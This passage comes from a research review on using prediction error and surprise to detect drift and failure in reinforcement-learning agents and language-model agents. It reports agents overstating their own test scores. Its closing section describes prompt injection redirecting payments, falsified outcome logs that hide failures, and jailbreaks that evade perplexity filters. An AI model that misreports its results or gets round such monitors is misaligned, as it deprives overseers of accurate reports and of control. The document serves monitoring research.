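| Kangaroo: floors swapped | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 |
| SeaQuest: changed gravity | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Cartpole: slight noise | 24.1 | 61.3 | 3.7 |
| Quadruped: high damping | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

The KL bound had a false-positive rate of 1% or less in every unchanged environment. RIQN averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the robots, and reached 68% on Cartpole. A detector that alarms so often will have short delays by chance, so RIQN's good result on Cartpole is weak evidence that it detects changes quickly. Even 1% may be too high for an operator. If that rate applies to each step, an episode of 1,000 steps could contain ten false alarms.

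The bound did badly when a change was hard to see. When the quadruped's damping was altered, the bound's scores separated normal from changed steps barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.51). The bound also raised false alarms when an agent met something unfamiliar. One agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right and had almost never seen it from the other side. When it did, the model raised an alarm, although the door had not changed. Training the agent from both sides raised detection accuracy in that test from 49% to 91%. An agent that has settled into a routine may therefore trigger alarms just by leaving it.

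These experiments show that a world model can react within a few steps to many visible changes. But they didn't include a reward alarm, so they can't show how much warning the operator would gain.

### What followed the KL bound

In a later paper, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, the same group (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) added noise to the sensors of agents in driving and navigation simulators and found that surprise grew with the noise. Their agent searches for a set of sensors with low surprise and ignores the others. In the driving simulator, it kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed, although at least one always remained intact. The approach relies on surprise coming from a faulty sensor, so it could discard a correct reading that is surprising for another reason, such as an obstacle that has just appeared.

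Prediction may not need a large model. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard tests, it matched or beat methods that use about 600 times as much computation.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) addresses a flaw in how researchers score detectors. Prediction error often rises towards the end of an episode, for example when a lander touches down. If researchers compare the steps after a change with those before it, this normal rise looks like a detection. The paper compared each changed run with a matching unchanged run at the same time step. Of eight detectors, the prediction-error method PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874. Delayed sensor readings remained difficult to detect because an old reading looks normal by itself, and the best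 detector reached only 0.697. Changes that took effect only when the agent chose one particular action were also difficult, with a best score of 0.636.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fifteen detectors in six environments. Under the old scoring method, eight of the fifteen were counted as detecting a change in runs where nothing had changed.

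The recommended detector measures something close to excess surprise. It computes the surprisal of the next state, given the current state and action, and subtracts the average surprisal at the same time step in normal runs. It then divides by the usual spread and averages the size of the deviation over 20 steps, so unusually low surprisal also counts. A more complex version, which also predicted each step backwards, had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, at 0.958. The simpler detector's average AUROC was not significantly different, and it raised alarms sooner. In tests of the complex version at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.040, while correcting for the time step raised it by only 0.009.

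This is good evidence that surprisal can reveal a changed environment, but not that it does so before performance drops. None of the fifteen detectors tracked reward. For three of the four changes in the main comparison, the researchers altered the recorded observations after the run ended, so the agent never reacted to the changes and they couldn't lower its reward.

High prediction error can also have harmless causes. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested a video world model on clips of a ball that either stopped or kept falling, above either a solid platform or a gap. The model's error was higher for stopping in both cases, although the ball can only stop at the platform and can only keep falling through the gap. A fixed threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips. The test did not involve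 an agent, but any detector based on raw error could make the same mistake.

### The bi-predictability experiments

The most direct comparison with reward comes from Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, and Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, which report the same experiment. They propose a measure called bi-predictability:

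P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

S is the observation, A is the action and S′ is the next observation. H is entropy, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the observation and action reduces uncertainty about the next observation. P can't exceed one half. The monitor also tracks forward uncertainty, backward uncertainty and the difference between them. Forward uncertainty is how uncertain the next observation remains given the observation and action. Backward uncertainty is how uncertain the observation and action remain given the next observation.

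None of the four is the surprisal of a forecast, though forward uncertainty comes closest. It equals the average surprisal of a forecaster who knows exactly how often each outcome followed each observation and action in the current window. But the monitor recalculates those frequencies for every window, so forward uncertainty measures how unpredictable the environment is now rather than whether the agent's old expectations still hold. If a fault changed the effects of an agent's actions but left them just as predictable, forward uncertainty could return to normal.

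The researchers trained 21 HalfCheetah agents, 11 with one standard method (SAC) and 10 with another (PPO), and froze them. They tested each agent with each of eight disturbances, for a total of 168 trials: noise on the motors (three levels), noise on the sensors (two levels), a push on the body (two levels) and 10% more gravity. Each trial ran for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the disturbance began at episode 15. The monitor calculated its signals over 300-step windows that moved forward 50 steps at a time. A signal counted as an alarm if it went more than three standard deviations from its pre-disturbance average, and reward had to pass the same test.

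| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay (windows) | Median delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 89.3% | 42 | 2,100 |
| Bi-predictability | 73.2% | 74 | 3,700 |
| Forward uncertainty | 70.8% | 69 | 3,450 |
| Backward uncertainty | 69.6% | 75 | 3,750 |
| Difference | 69.0% | 67 | 3,350 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 | 9,200 |

The monitor had a detection rate of 89.3% and a delay of about two episodes, compared with 44.0% and about nine episodes for reward. The comparison is unfair because the false-alarm rates were not matched. The monitor raises an alarm if any of its four signals crosses a limit, while the reward baseline uses only one. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did no dedicated false-positive analysis on separate undisturbed runs.

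Some of the detections, by the monitor and by reward, may be false alarms that happened to come after the disturbance. A normally distributed signal lies outside three standard deviations 0.27% of the time. The 36 episodes from the disturbance onwards contain 120 non-overlapping windows, so even without a disturbance, one signal would have roughly a 28% chance of crossing its limit at least once. For four independent signals, the chance would be roughly 73%. The monitor's four signals are related, so its chance of a false alarm probably lies between 28% and 73%.

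Comparing single signals is fairer. Each still detected about 70% of the disturbances, well above 44%, and had a shorter median delay. However, the new signals had clearly larger effect sizes only for the SAC agents. For the PPO agents, single signals were about as sensitive as reward, and the monitor's advantage came from combining them, which is also when the false-alarm problem is greatest.

The medians also cover different sets of trials. The reward alarm detected fewer than half of the disturbances, so a median over all 168 trials would be undefined. The figure of 184 windows must cover only the trials in which the reward alarm sounded.

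It is unclear whether the detection analysis included unstable agents. According to the first paper, the researchers excluded five of the 21 agents because their rewards varied too much before the disturbance. That should leave 128 trials, but both papers report 168 trials and a statistical test on 21 agents. If the researchers did exclude the five, the results apply only to agents with a steady baseline, and an operator can't choose to monitor only those.

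The normal value of P, about 0.33, may partly reflect small samples. If every observation and every action in a window were different, P would be exactly one third, however the agent behaved. For a system without actions, the same effect would give one half, close to the 0.48 measured for a double pendulum. Changes in P may still be informative, but this effect weakens the claim that one third is a general signature of agency.

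Semarx Research, the company behind the monitor, employs all three authors on the second paper and three of the five on the first. An independent replication should include a stronger reward alarm, since Greenberg and Mannor had shown on the same simulated robot that a simple average can miss declines that a weighted test finds. The replication should also separate disturbances that eventually lowered reward from those that did not, because an alarm about slight sensor noise that never affects the robot's running is not an early warning of failure.

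### A robot that retrains itself

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used an alarm to start repairs. Their agents run on DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. Developers often discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach had proposed keeping it to check whether a situation is familiar to the agent in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025).

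At every step, the model predicts the observations and rewards of the next 15 steps. The system later compares these predictions with what happened and averages the absolute errors into one observation error and one reward error. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling average, the agent starts learning again from new experience. It stops learning when reward, prediction errors and several internal training measures have settled. Much like the entries of an outcome log, these are the agent's own predictions with known outcomes, but the system scores them by the size of their error, not by the probability they gave to the outcome.

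| Change | First signs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker: gear ratio of a random joint halved | Reward fell and reward error rose at once | Near normal within 10,000 steps (2 minutes of simulated time), with slightly lower reward |
| Simulated four-legged robot: motors of one leg cut to a third of their speed | Reward fell markedly | Stable walking after about 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
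| Model car: moved from simulation to a real track | Observation error surged, then reward fell | Steadier driving after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes); reward near its simulated level after 40,000 |
| Same car: socks on the rear wheels | Reward fell by about 20%; observation error barely moved | Slower driving without skids, after about 10,000 steps |

Only the car's move to the real track clearly produced a warning before reward fell. With the walker and the four-legged robot, the fault disrupted movement immediately. The reward error can't give early warning in such cases because it rises only once the reward is lower than predicted.

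With the socks on, the car began to skid in corners, and the prediction error for its rate of turning rose sharply. Averaging the errors hid this rise because the other readings were still easy to predict. A separate alarm for each reading would probably have caught it.

Domberg and Schildbach describe the alarms as rapid but give neither delays in steps nor a false-alarm rate. A false alarm would start unnecessary retraining, which is risky because the agent has to make mistakes to learn. Recovery can also fail. One of the four-legged robot's runs never settled, and the system eventually ended the recovery attempt.

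### The advantage of dense feedback

Prediction error can give early warning of a drop in reward only if odd readings appear before performance falls. The model car's readings were wrong as soon as it reached the real track, but it lost reward only once it drove badly. A robot that stumbles as soon as its leg weakens gives almost no such warning.

Even a short gap is easy to use in these environments because feedback arrives quickly. The car takes 20 steps a second, and each step brings several sensor readings that test the model's last prediction. HalfCheetah supplies 17 readings per step. The bi-predictability monitor's median delay of 2,100 steps would last 105 seconds at the car's pace. The shop agent, with 50 resolved predictions a day, would need 42 days to log 2,100 predictions. Each of its predictions might provide more evidence, but some outcomes would arrive hours late.

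Reward is dense in most of these tasks too, which helps the rival alarm. If an agent learned only at the end of a long task whether it succeeded, its prediction errors would have more time to give a warning first, provided it made enough predictions along the way.

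## Experiments on language-model agents

A coding agent gets feedback far more slowly than a simulated robot. It may work for 15 minutes before a test suite shows whether its repair is right, and most of what it sees in the meantime is text, which is hard to score against a prediction. No direct test of an outcome log is available, so the evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of such a test.

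### Systems that already check predictions

*Agent Drift* (2026) comes closest to proposing the signal. It describes an index of 12 measures for long-running agents. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the accuracy an agent predicted and the accuracy it achieved. If forecasts and results diverge, this measure should rise along with excess surprise. The index also includes measures such as how often the agent uses each tool, so a change in the total would not show whether the forecasts had gone wrong.

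*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a system with nearly all the parts of an outcome log. A forecasting program assigns a probability to each possible result of another agent's run, such as not finishing or finishing without producing any code. When the result is known, the system scores the forecast and averages the losses. It uses these losses to decide how to improve the agent, but an operator could also feed them to CUSUM.

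Other systems check predictions that carry no probabilities. In *PreAct* (2026), an agent that operates a computer replays a stored routine for a task it has done before. Before each action, it compares the screen with a stored prediction and returns control to the language model if they don't match. *Schema* (2026) does much the same in games, cancelling the rest of the plan after the first wrong prediction. Both systems treat predictions as certain, so a single wrong one stops the routine or plan. This works where the same action always has the same effect. In a shop where one tool call in ten fails by chance, this approach would interrupt the agent every ten calls on average.

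*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that works alongside a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts the agent's beliefs about it. The agent earned about as much reward as versions that replanned every ten steps or on the advice of another language model, while replanning far less often. Surprise can therefore be a useful signal for when to replan, at least when a partner's visible behaviour provides constant feedback.

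Agents also make predictions without being asked. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) searched agents' written reasoning for explicit predictions of the environment's next reply and marked each one right or wrong. In one task, the agent correctly predicted that a mail server would reject unknown recipients before consulting its routing table. Such predictions would suit an outcome log if the agent attached a probability to each.

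### How steady the forecasts are

Badly calibrated forecasts are less of a problem for a drift alarm than forecasts whose errors move around for harmless reasons.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of resolving each. Its forecasts for 87 of them were far too high, implying about 54 successes when it had nine. They were still fairly good at ranking the problems it resolved above those it didn't (AUROC 0.714).

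Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured how forecast error changes with task difficulty. They gave three models descriptions of command-line tasks from an easier and a harder benchmark, and asked for the probability of success before the model started each task. The table shows the approximate forecasts and success rates, with the surprise that a log would contain if every forecast equalled the model's average forecast.

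| Model | Benchmark | Average forecast | Success rate | Average surprisal (nats) | Excess surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | easier | 86% | 73% | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| GLM-5.2 | harder | 77% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Tmax-9B | easier | 77% | 55% | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Tmax-9B | harder | 56% | 32% | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | easier | 80% | 42% | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | harder | 63% | 22% | 0.87 | 0.21 |

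On the harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B succeeds half as often, yet its average surprise is lower because its forecasts are closer to 50%, where a failure adds less surprise. Excess surprise falls for all three models, even though their overconfidence grows by two or three percentage points. Real forecasts vary from task to task, so the true figures will differ somewhat, and the benchmarks are separate sets of tasks rather than one stream that changed. But if customers began to request harder tasks, an operator could see surprise fall while failures became more common.

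An unannounced change of model is easier to detect. If a provider replaced GLM-5.2 with Qwen3.5-9B on the easier tasks, average surprise would rise from 0.64 to 1.03 nats. The CUSUM formulas given earlier imply that a detector given both success rates, and set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, would need about 21 tasks to detect the change. The agent would fail 12 of those tasks, instead of the usual six. Simply counting failures would work equally well here.

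Upgrading the model can also shift the baseline. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates in the mid-90s for several runs that actually scored below 50%. Opus 5 mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. The agents estimated scores, not probabilities of success, but an operator who moves from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 should still expect the usual level of excess surprise to shift and will need a new reference period.

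The error in a model's confidence changes even within one task. Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each repair. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, against a true success rate of 27%, so it went from much too confident to not confident enough. The drop gave hardly any information about whether a repair would fail, since confidence fell about as far in the repairs that worked. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar weakness in long web searches. Halfway through, one model's confidence averaged 77%, but its success rate was 31%. Its confidence began to separate successes from failures only near the end of a run, and two other ways of asking for its confidence gave the same pattern.

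After Hathidara trained an agent on the outcomes of its attempts, the agent's confidence at the first step indicated which tasks it was likely to fail. The confidence was much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In the household chores and text games, the step number and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence did (AUROC 0.787 and 0.855, against 0.681 and 0.722).

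That result is disappointing for somebody who wants to stop a failing attempt, but it may be enough for a drift alarm. An agent that recognises hard tasks will lower its forecasts of success when such tasks become more common, which avoids a false alarm. If a broken tool causes the agent to fail a task that looks easy, the failure will be surprising.

Stated confidence does better in some settings. Zhao and colleagues found that on a common test of tool calls, agents from two model families judged themselves about as well as a second model did, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.77. The popular alternative of asking an agent several times and checking whether its answers agree did badly on the most repetitive agents, because they produced the same call in 94% to 96% of repeats, whether it was right or wrong.

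### Failures that trigger no check

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, ran the most careful test of whether agents' own expectations reveal a changed environment. In their experiments, an agent writes a program for a task, runs it, studies its failures and revises the code until it scores well. The program then runs alone, without calling a language model. In some formats the agent also has to write down what its rules rely on, as assumptions that the program tests at every step. These are the author's own predictions with known outcomes, as in an outcome log, but without probabilities. An assumption counts as broken, and raises an alarm, once events have contradicted it at least three times and more often than they confirmed it. (In one domain, a single contradiction is enough.)

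The experiments covered five domains: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated online service that has to add and remove servers as demand changes, and AppWorld, where the program compiles a daily report from several applications. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote the programs for the main results. Parts of the study were repeated with Claude Code and five open models.

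Cao and colleagues froze the programs and then altered the environment, for example by changing what an action does or what an API reply means, or by delaying an observation. They kept a change only if the task could still be done. All but nine of the changes came from sessions that had not been shown the programs or their results. A program failed if it kept less than half of its original score over ten episodes, and a detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

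Two outside detectors use the same records. The outcome rule raises an alarm when an episode's count of successes, such as divers rescued, falls below half the program's usual average. The general monitor learns the range of many statistics from 20 normal episodes and raises an alarm when the program's statistics leave those ranges. The table gives results for Codex's programs.

| Domain | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | General monitor's alarms on changes the program withstood |
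|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

In the first three domains, a one-line rule that monitored the outcome did far better than all the assumptions the agent had written. It raised alarms on at most 11% of the changes that the program withstood. Craftax was the exception, where the agent's checks caught all the failures, though there were only eight. The general monitor was useless there because it also raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days.

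In one Seaquest program, a correct check missed a total failure. The player steers a submarine and picks up divers. The program assumed that touching a diver adds one to the number on board, and it checked this at every touch. Then a change made the divers swim away. The submarine never touched a diver again, so the check never ran again, and rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero without an alarm in any of the ten episodes.

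An outcome log can miss failures in the same way. If an agent logs a forecast only when it is about to pick something up, and it never gets that far, the log records no failed forecast. Average surprise is then calculated from the remaining forecasts, which may all come true. Cao and colleagues found a remedy that applies directly to outcome logs. Alarms based on how often each Seaquest check was contradicted, compared with normal episodes, still missed 61% of failures. Adding how often each check was confirmed reduced the misses to 15%, with false alarms on about 4% of unchanged episodes. They chose these settings on the same data that produced these results, but the rule then missed only 11% to 20% of failures for other groups of Codex programs. An operator should therefore count the forecasts of each kind in the log as well as score them.

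Better statistical methods still missed many failures when they monitored task progress. Of all 295 Seaquest failures, including those of programs without checks, CUSUM missed 67%, and another classic detector, which gives recent data more weight, missed 46%. A typical program completes only about two rescues per episode, which may be too few events for a sequential detector.

The agents were capable of better checks. In new Seaquest and AppWorld sessions, Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that the program would run unattended and that its author would be called back only if an assumption broke. The share of failures that Codex's programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The researchers had wrongly predicted in writing that a large gap would remain. Every informed Seaquest program included a check that rescues kept happening within a time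 limit, and without it the programs would have missed 70% of failures, about as many as before. In AppWorld, where a program can't see whether its report is correct, Codex compared answers to the same question from different API calls. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84% to 100% of their AppWorld failures. When the researchers instead asked for more coverage, telling Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms on 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

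Detecting a change is easier than detecting harm. The general monitor detects nearly every change in the games and the online service, including those that don't matter. The outcome rule detects mostly harmful changes, but it requires someone who can observe the outcome. Average surprise falls between the two, because it tracks harm only if the agent forecasts events that the harm affects. A forecast such as "a rescue within the next 500 steps" would have revealed that the divers were fleeing, but "touching a diver adds one" could not.

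Whether alarms about harmless changes are tolerable depends on how much value each response loses. When called, Codex could repair most of the failures its own checks had missed, including all 37 in the online service and 69 of 77 in Seaquest. In replays of ten-day deployments of the online service, with the change coming before day 4, programs that failed delivered 37% of their normal value if nobody called the agent, 56% with the agent's own checks and 83% with the general monitor. When the researchers included harmless changes and deducted a full day's value for every repair session, the general monitor still delivered more than the agent's own checks, at 81% against 70%. It would no longer do so if each session lost more than 3.7 days' value.

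The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. In Seaquest, five changes produced 187 of the 295 failures, and the interval for the 52% missed runs from 32% to 71%. In AppWorld, the researchers settled on a definition of failure after seeing that two earlier definitions gave too few failures. They then registered the definition and repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of 112 failures.

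### Surprise at the agent's behaviour

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* applies CUSUM to the surprise of a separate model that predicts the agent's behavior, rather than to the agent's own surprise. Sunny Dubey collected 2,823 agent runs in 25 datasets. The agents used small open models from the Qwen and Llama families and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much less capable than today's best models. Dubey trained a small neural network on healthy runs to predict numerical features of each next step: the wording of the output, the uncertainty of the tokens, and facts about the action such as its type and duration. Surprise was the squared prediction error, scaled by its usual size. CUSUM added up surprise separately for each of the three groups of features, and the alarm was based on the largest total. Scoring each step took about a fifth of a millisecond.

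Dubey injected faults at known steps and measured how many of the affected runs the monitor caught. The ranges cover up to nine datasets from real deployments of the agents.

| Fault | Share of runs detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors set off further errors | 17–100% |
| Agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
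| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor detected changes in the agent's behaviour well but was poor at detecting corrupted information that left the behaviour unchanged. Adding nine features that describe the content of tool results, such as whether a document is relevant to the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% without reducing detection of other changes. Detection did not improve on some datasets because the corruption left the text of the results unchanged. The monitor still could not detect a wrong but plausible number, whatever its cause.

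Detection depended heavily on how many steps the agent took after the fault began. The monitor's detection rate was only 9 percentage points above that of a simpler detector with no memory when the agent took three or fewer steps, but 40 points above it when the agent took nine or more. In another research group's collection of runs, however, 61% of failures ended within three steps of onset, and only 7% lasted nine or more. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught about half of these longer failures and just under 5% of all failures in the collection.

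The monitor also failed to carry over from one model to another. Dubey calibrated it on an agent running on a Qwen model and applied it to one running on a Llama model, with the same tasks, tools and faults. It performed near chance (AUROC 0.527) and raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent raised the AUROC to 0.885. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result for models meant to warn of failing memory in agents. When these models were frozen and applied to a new setting, they detected 18% of cases and gave false alarms in 57%.

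Those 75% would count as correct detections of drift if a provider had secretly replaced the Qwen model with the Llama model. But the alarms would not have helped the operator find which runs were going wrong, and the operator would have had to collect new healthy runs after the swap before the monitor was useful.

Simple checks with fixed rules did better than the monitor on the same runs. One recomputes the total that an agent reports from the tool results it received. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63, or 17%. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every required call, raised the share caught to 96%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 new runs, the first check caught 54% of failures and the two together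 caught 93%, again with no false alarms. A third check tests whether a tool's reply has a form that the tool can produce. It flagged 46% of runs with corrupted context, nearly always within a step of the fault, and none of 1,825 healthy runs.

These checks need no reference period or threshold, but somebody has to know in advance what a correct result looks like. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) learned such rules, for example that a price can't be negative, from earlier runs and published tool specifications. When a result broke a rule, the agent received a notice listing tools it could use to recover, and in one benchmark the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. Without the list, the gain disappeared. Detection fell to 46% on faults outside the learned rules' vocabulary. Surprise would be most valuable for faults like these, which nobody had thought to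 write a rule for.

It is less clear whether surprise would reveal failures outside the laboratory. Dubey also examined 30 runs without injected faults, in which the model's output was more random than usual. Eleven of these runs failed. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer, and a simple check for an empty final step detected all seven. In three, the agent made up a figure, and the monitor detected one of them. The monitor also raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, even when its baseline came from equally random runs.

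### A decline that becomes the baseline

Language models often get worse during a long conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) examines whether anything gives warning of this decline. In the main experiment, three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) had to track things like warehouse stock or a budget over 100 turns. Each turn reported some events and asked a question with an exact answer. When the models saw the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never got harder. When they saw only the newest message and a correct summary of the current state, accuracy stayed between 65% and 71% over turns 21 to 100.

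Şenol tested three signals that a deployed system can compute without knowing the right answers: whether repeated replies agree, how similar they are, and whether the reasoning steps contradict each other. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while the similarity of repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was reasoning consistently from a wrong picture of the warehouse.

Calibrated detectors caught few of the changes. One replay joined sessions from an earlier experiment and switched partway from conversations without the model's own replies to conversations with them. The best detector caught the switch in 6.7% of streams, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate allowed by the thresholds. In the 100-turn conversations, detectors on signals other than accuracy caught at most 11% of the scheduled increases or decreases in difficulty within 33 turns. The monitor averaged over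 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. By then the collapse had already happened and failure was normal. The unchanged conversations meant to define normal behaviour had collapsed in the same way.

When the correct summary replaced the history, the scheduled changes were the only ones left to detect. A version of CUSUM that used the first 30 turns as a fixed reference caught 13 to 15 of 18 changes per model when it monitored whether each answer was right, and five to eight when it monitored only how coherent the reasoning was. Şenol designed this version after seeing the earlier results, and its threshold did not transfer well. With accuracy as the signal, it raised alarms in three of 12 unchanged conversations with Llama. Still, the comparison favours an outcome log over signals drawn from the text alone.

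Hafez and colleagues inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks into conversations. Their bi-predictability measure, computed from token statistics, did react, in all nine trials of every condition. But a contradiction disturbs the text at once, whereas Şenol's models went wrong without any disturbance, so a monitor of the text had little to detect. Dubey's monitor performed equally well without token statistics.

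Şenol also worked out how much a single conversation could reveal at best. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a monitor averages the latest n answers. For a 5% chance of a false alarm at one look and an 80% chance of detection, accuracy has to fall by at least

(1.645 σ₀ + 0.842 σ₁) / √n

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the change. With 20 answers from one conversation, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points. With 20 answers from each of six conversations it is 10 points, and with 18 conversations it is 5. Repeated looks make matters worse. In simulations of the detectors Şenol actually used, one conversation was enough only for a drop of about 50 points.

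### Why the warnings are weaker than a robot's

Much of the difference comes from the amount of feedback. A robot's episode could run for hundreds of steps after a joint weakened, while many of the agent failures Dubey studied lasted only three steps.

An agent's feedback is also less closely tied to its success than a robot's. If a robot's leg drags, the sensor readings and the reward are both likely to suffer, but an agent can go on receiving normal replies long after it has lost track of the task. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, reconstructed what agents appeared to believe about a task at each step and compared it with the true state. In tests of a general assistant, actions often remained valid while the agent's picture of the task was badly wrong, especially when it drew intermediate conclusions. In those cases, a log of whether each call succeeded would show nothing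 unusual. Their results on predicting collapse were similar to Dubey's. Stress that the researchers injected into a puzzle predicted collapse almost perfectly (AUROC 0.979), while naturally occurring strain predicted it only modestly.

Agents may largely ignore odd feedback. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the agents' environments. On one benchmark, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. An agent that ignores a ready-made answer may also ignore signs that an API has changed, and keep stating its old probabilities. This could make drift easier to detect in an outcome log, since stale forecasts keep surprise high for longer, but it would hinder any scheme that relies on the agent to report that something is wrong.

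Operators can draw on many sessions at once, which most of these experiments lack. A busy support agent may hold hundreds of conversations in a day. Pooling them helps detect changes that affect them all, such as a new version of a supplier's software or a model replaced without notice. It does little to detect a single conversation that goes wrong at turn 15 for unrelated reasons, because a few wrong forecasts are hard to notice among thousands of correct ones.

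## Corrupted data and deliberate manipulation

A seller who profits from a purchasing agent's mistakes has a reason to hide any faults they introduce, unlike the researchers in the experiments described so far. Data can also be corrupted by accident, for example when a feed breaks. In either case, the effect on average surprise depends on which data the corruption affects.

### Four places to interfere

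The table compares surprise in the log with the detector's baseline.

| Target | Surprise is higher if | Surprise is the same if | Surprise is lower if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the agent reads | false data lead to forecasts that fail | the agent does the wrong thing but predicts the result correctly | the agent switches to more predictable actions |
| The environment's responses | expected successes become failures | false replies report success as often as usual | every call reports success |
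| The reference examples | the examples contain too few failures | the examples have typical surprise despite the corruption | the examples contain too many failures |
| The recorded outcomes | successes enter the log as failures | the two kinds of error cancel out | failures enter the log as successes |

If a stock feed is false, the purchasing agent places orders that it expects to go through, and surprise rises when they fail. But in an attack known as prompt injection, hidden instructions on a web page can lead the agent to pay the wrong account. The payment call then succeeds as forecast, so surprise doesn't change.

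False responses can make an agent look better, because a tool that reports success every time lowers average surprise. If false responses are no more likely than genuine ones to be error messages, the average does not change. Dubey's monitor also had trouble detecting corrupted content that left an agent's behaviour unchanged.

Corrupt reference examples shift the baseline without changing the log. If corruption makes the failure rate in those examples 20% instead of the true 10%, a later fall in the success rate to 80% would match the baseline, and the detector would not flag it.

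Accidental errors in the recorded outcomes are easier to notice than deliberate ones. If faulty software reverses 5% of entries at random, it turns far more successes into failures than failures into successes, because successes are nine times as common. Recorded failures rise from 10% to 14%, and at a forecast of 0.90 average surprisal rises from 0.325 to 0.413 nats. Someone who wants to hide failures would only have reason to change failures into successes, so average surprisal would fall.

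The operator also can't tell from a rise in surprise whether someone caused it deliberately. Banerjee and Raju, who use surprise to divide risk among an AI system's data, hardware and model, concede that behaviour alone may not identify the source.

### Surprise at hostile text

An early method of detecting attacks measured surprise in the text a model reads, not in the outcomes of its actions. Around 2023, automated attacks added gibberish strings to prompts to override a model's safety training. Nearly 90% of the strings from one such attack had a perplexity above 1,000, and a simple threshold could catch them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token surprisal, so 1,000 corresponds to 6.9 nats per token.

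The filter fails against attacks written in ordinary language. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested it on 100 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. Most came from public sources. The filter detected none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the 3,000 runs ended in a successful jailbreak. Those runs are the same 100 prompts counted for six models and five thresholds, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be.

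Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, found much the same on other data. Their perplexity filter missed 99% of text jailbreaks and 67% of text injections. They had set its threshold to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data, but it flagged 33% of harmless texts in the test data. They also asked GPT-4.1-Mini, a small commercial model, to judge each text. It missed 7% of the jailbreaks and 1% of the injections and raised no false alarms. By 2026, researchers used perplexity filters mainly as a baseline for newer detectors.

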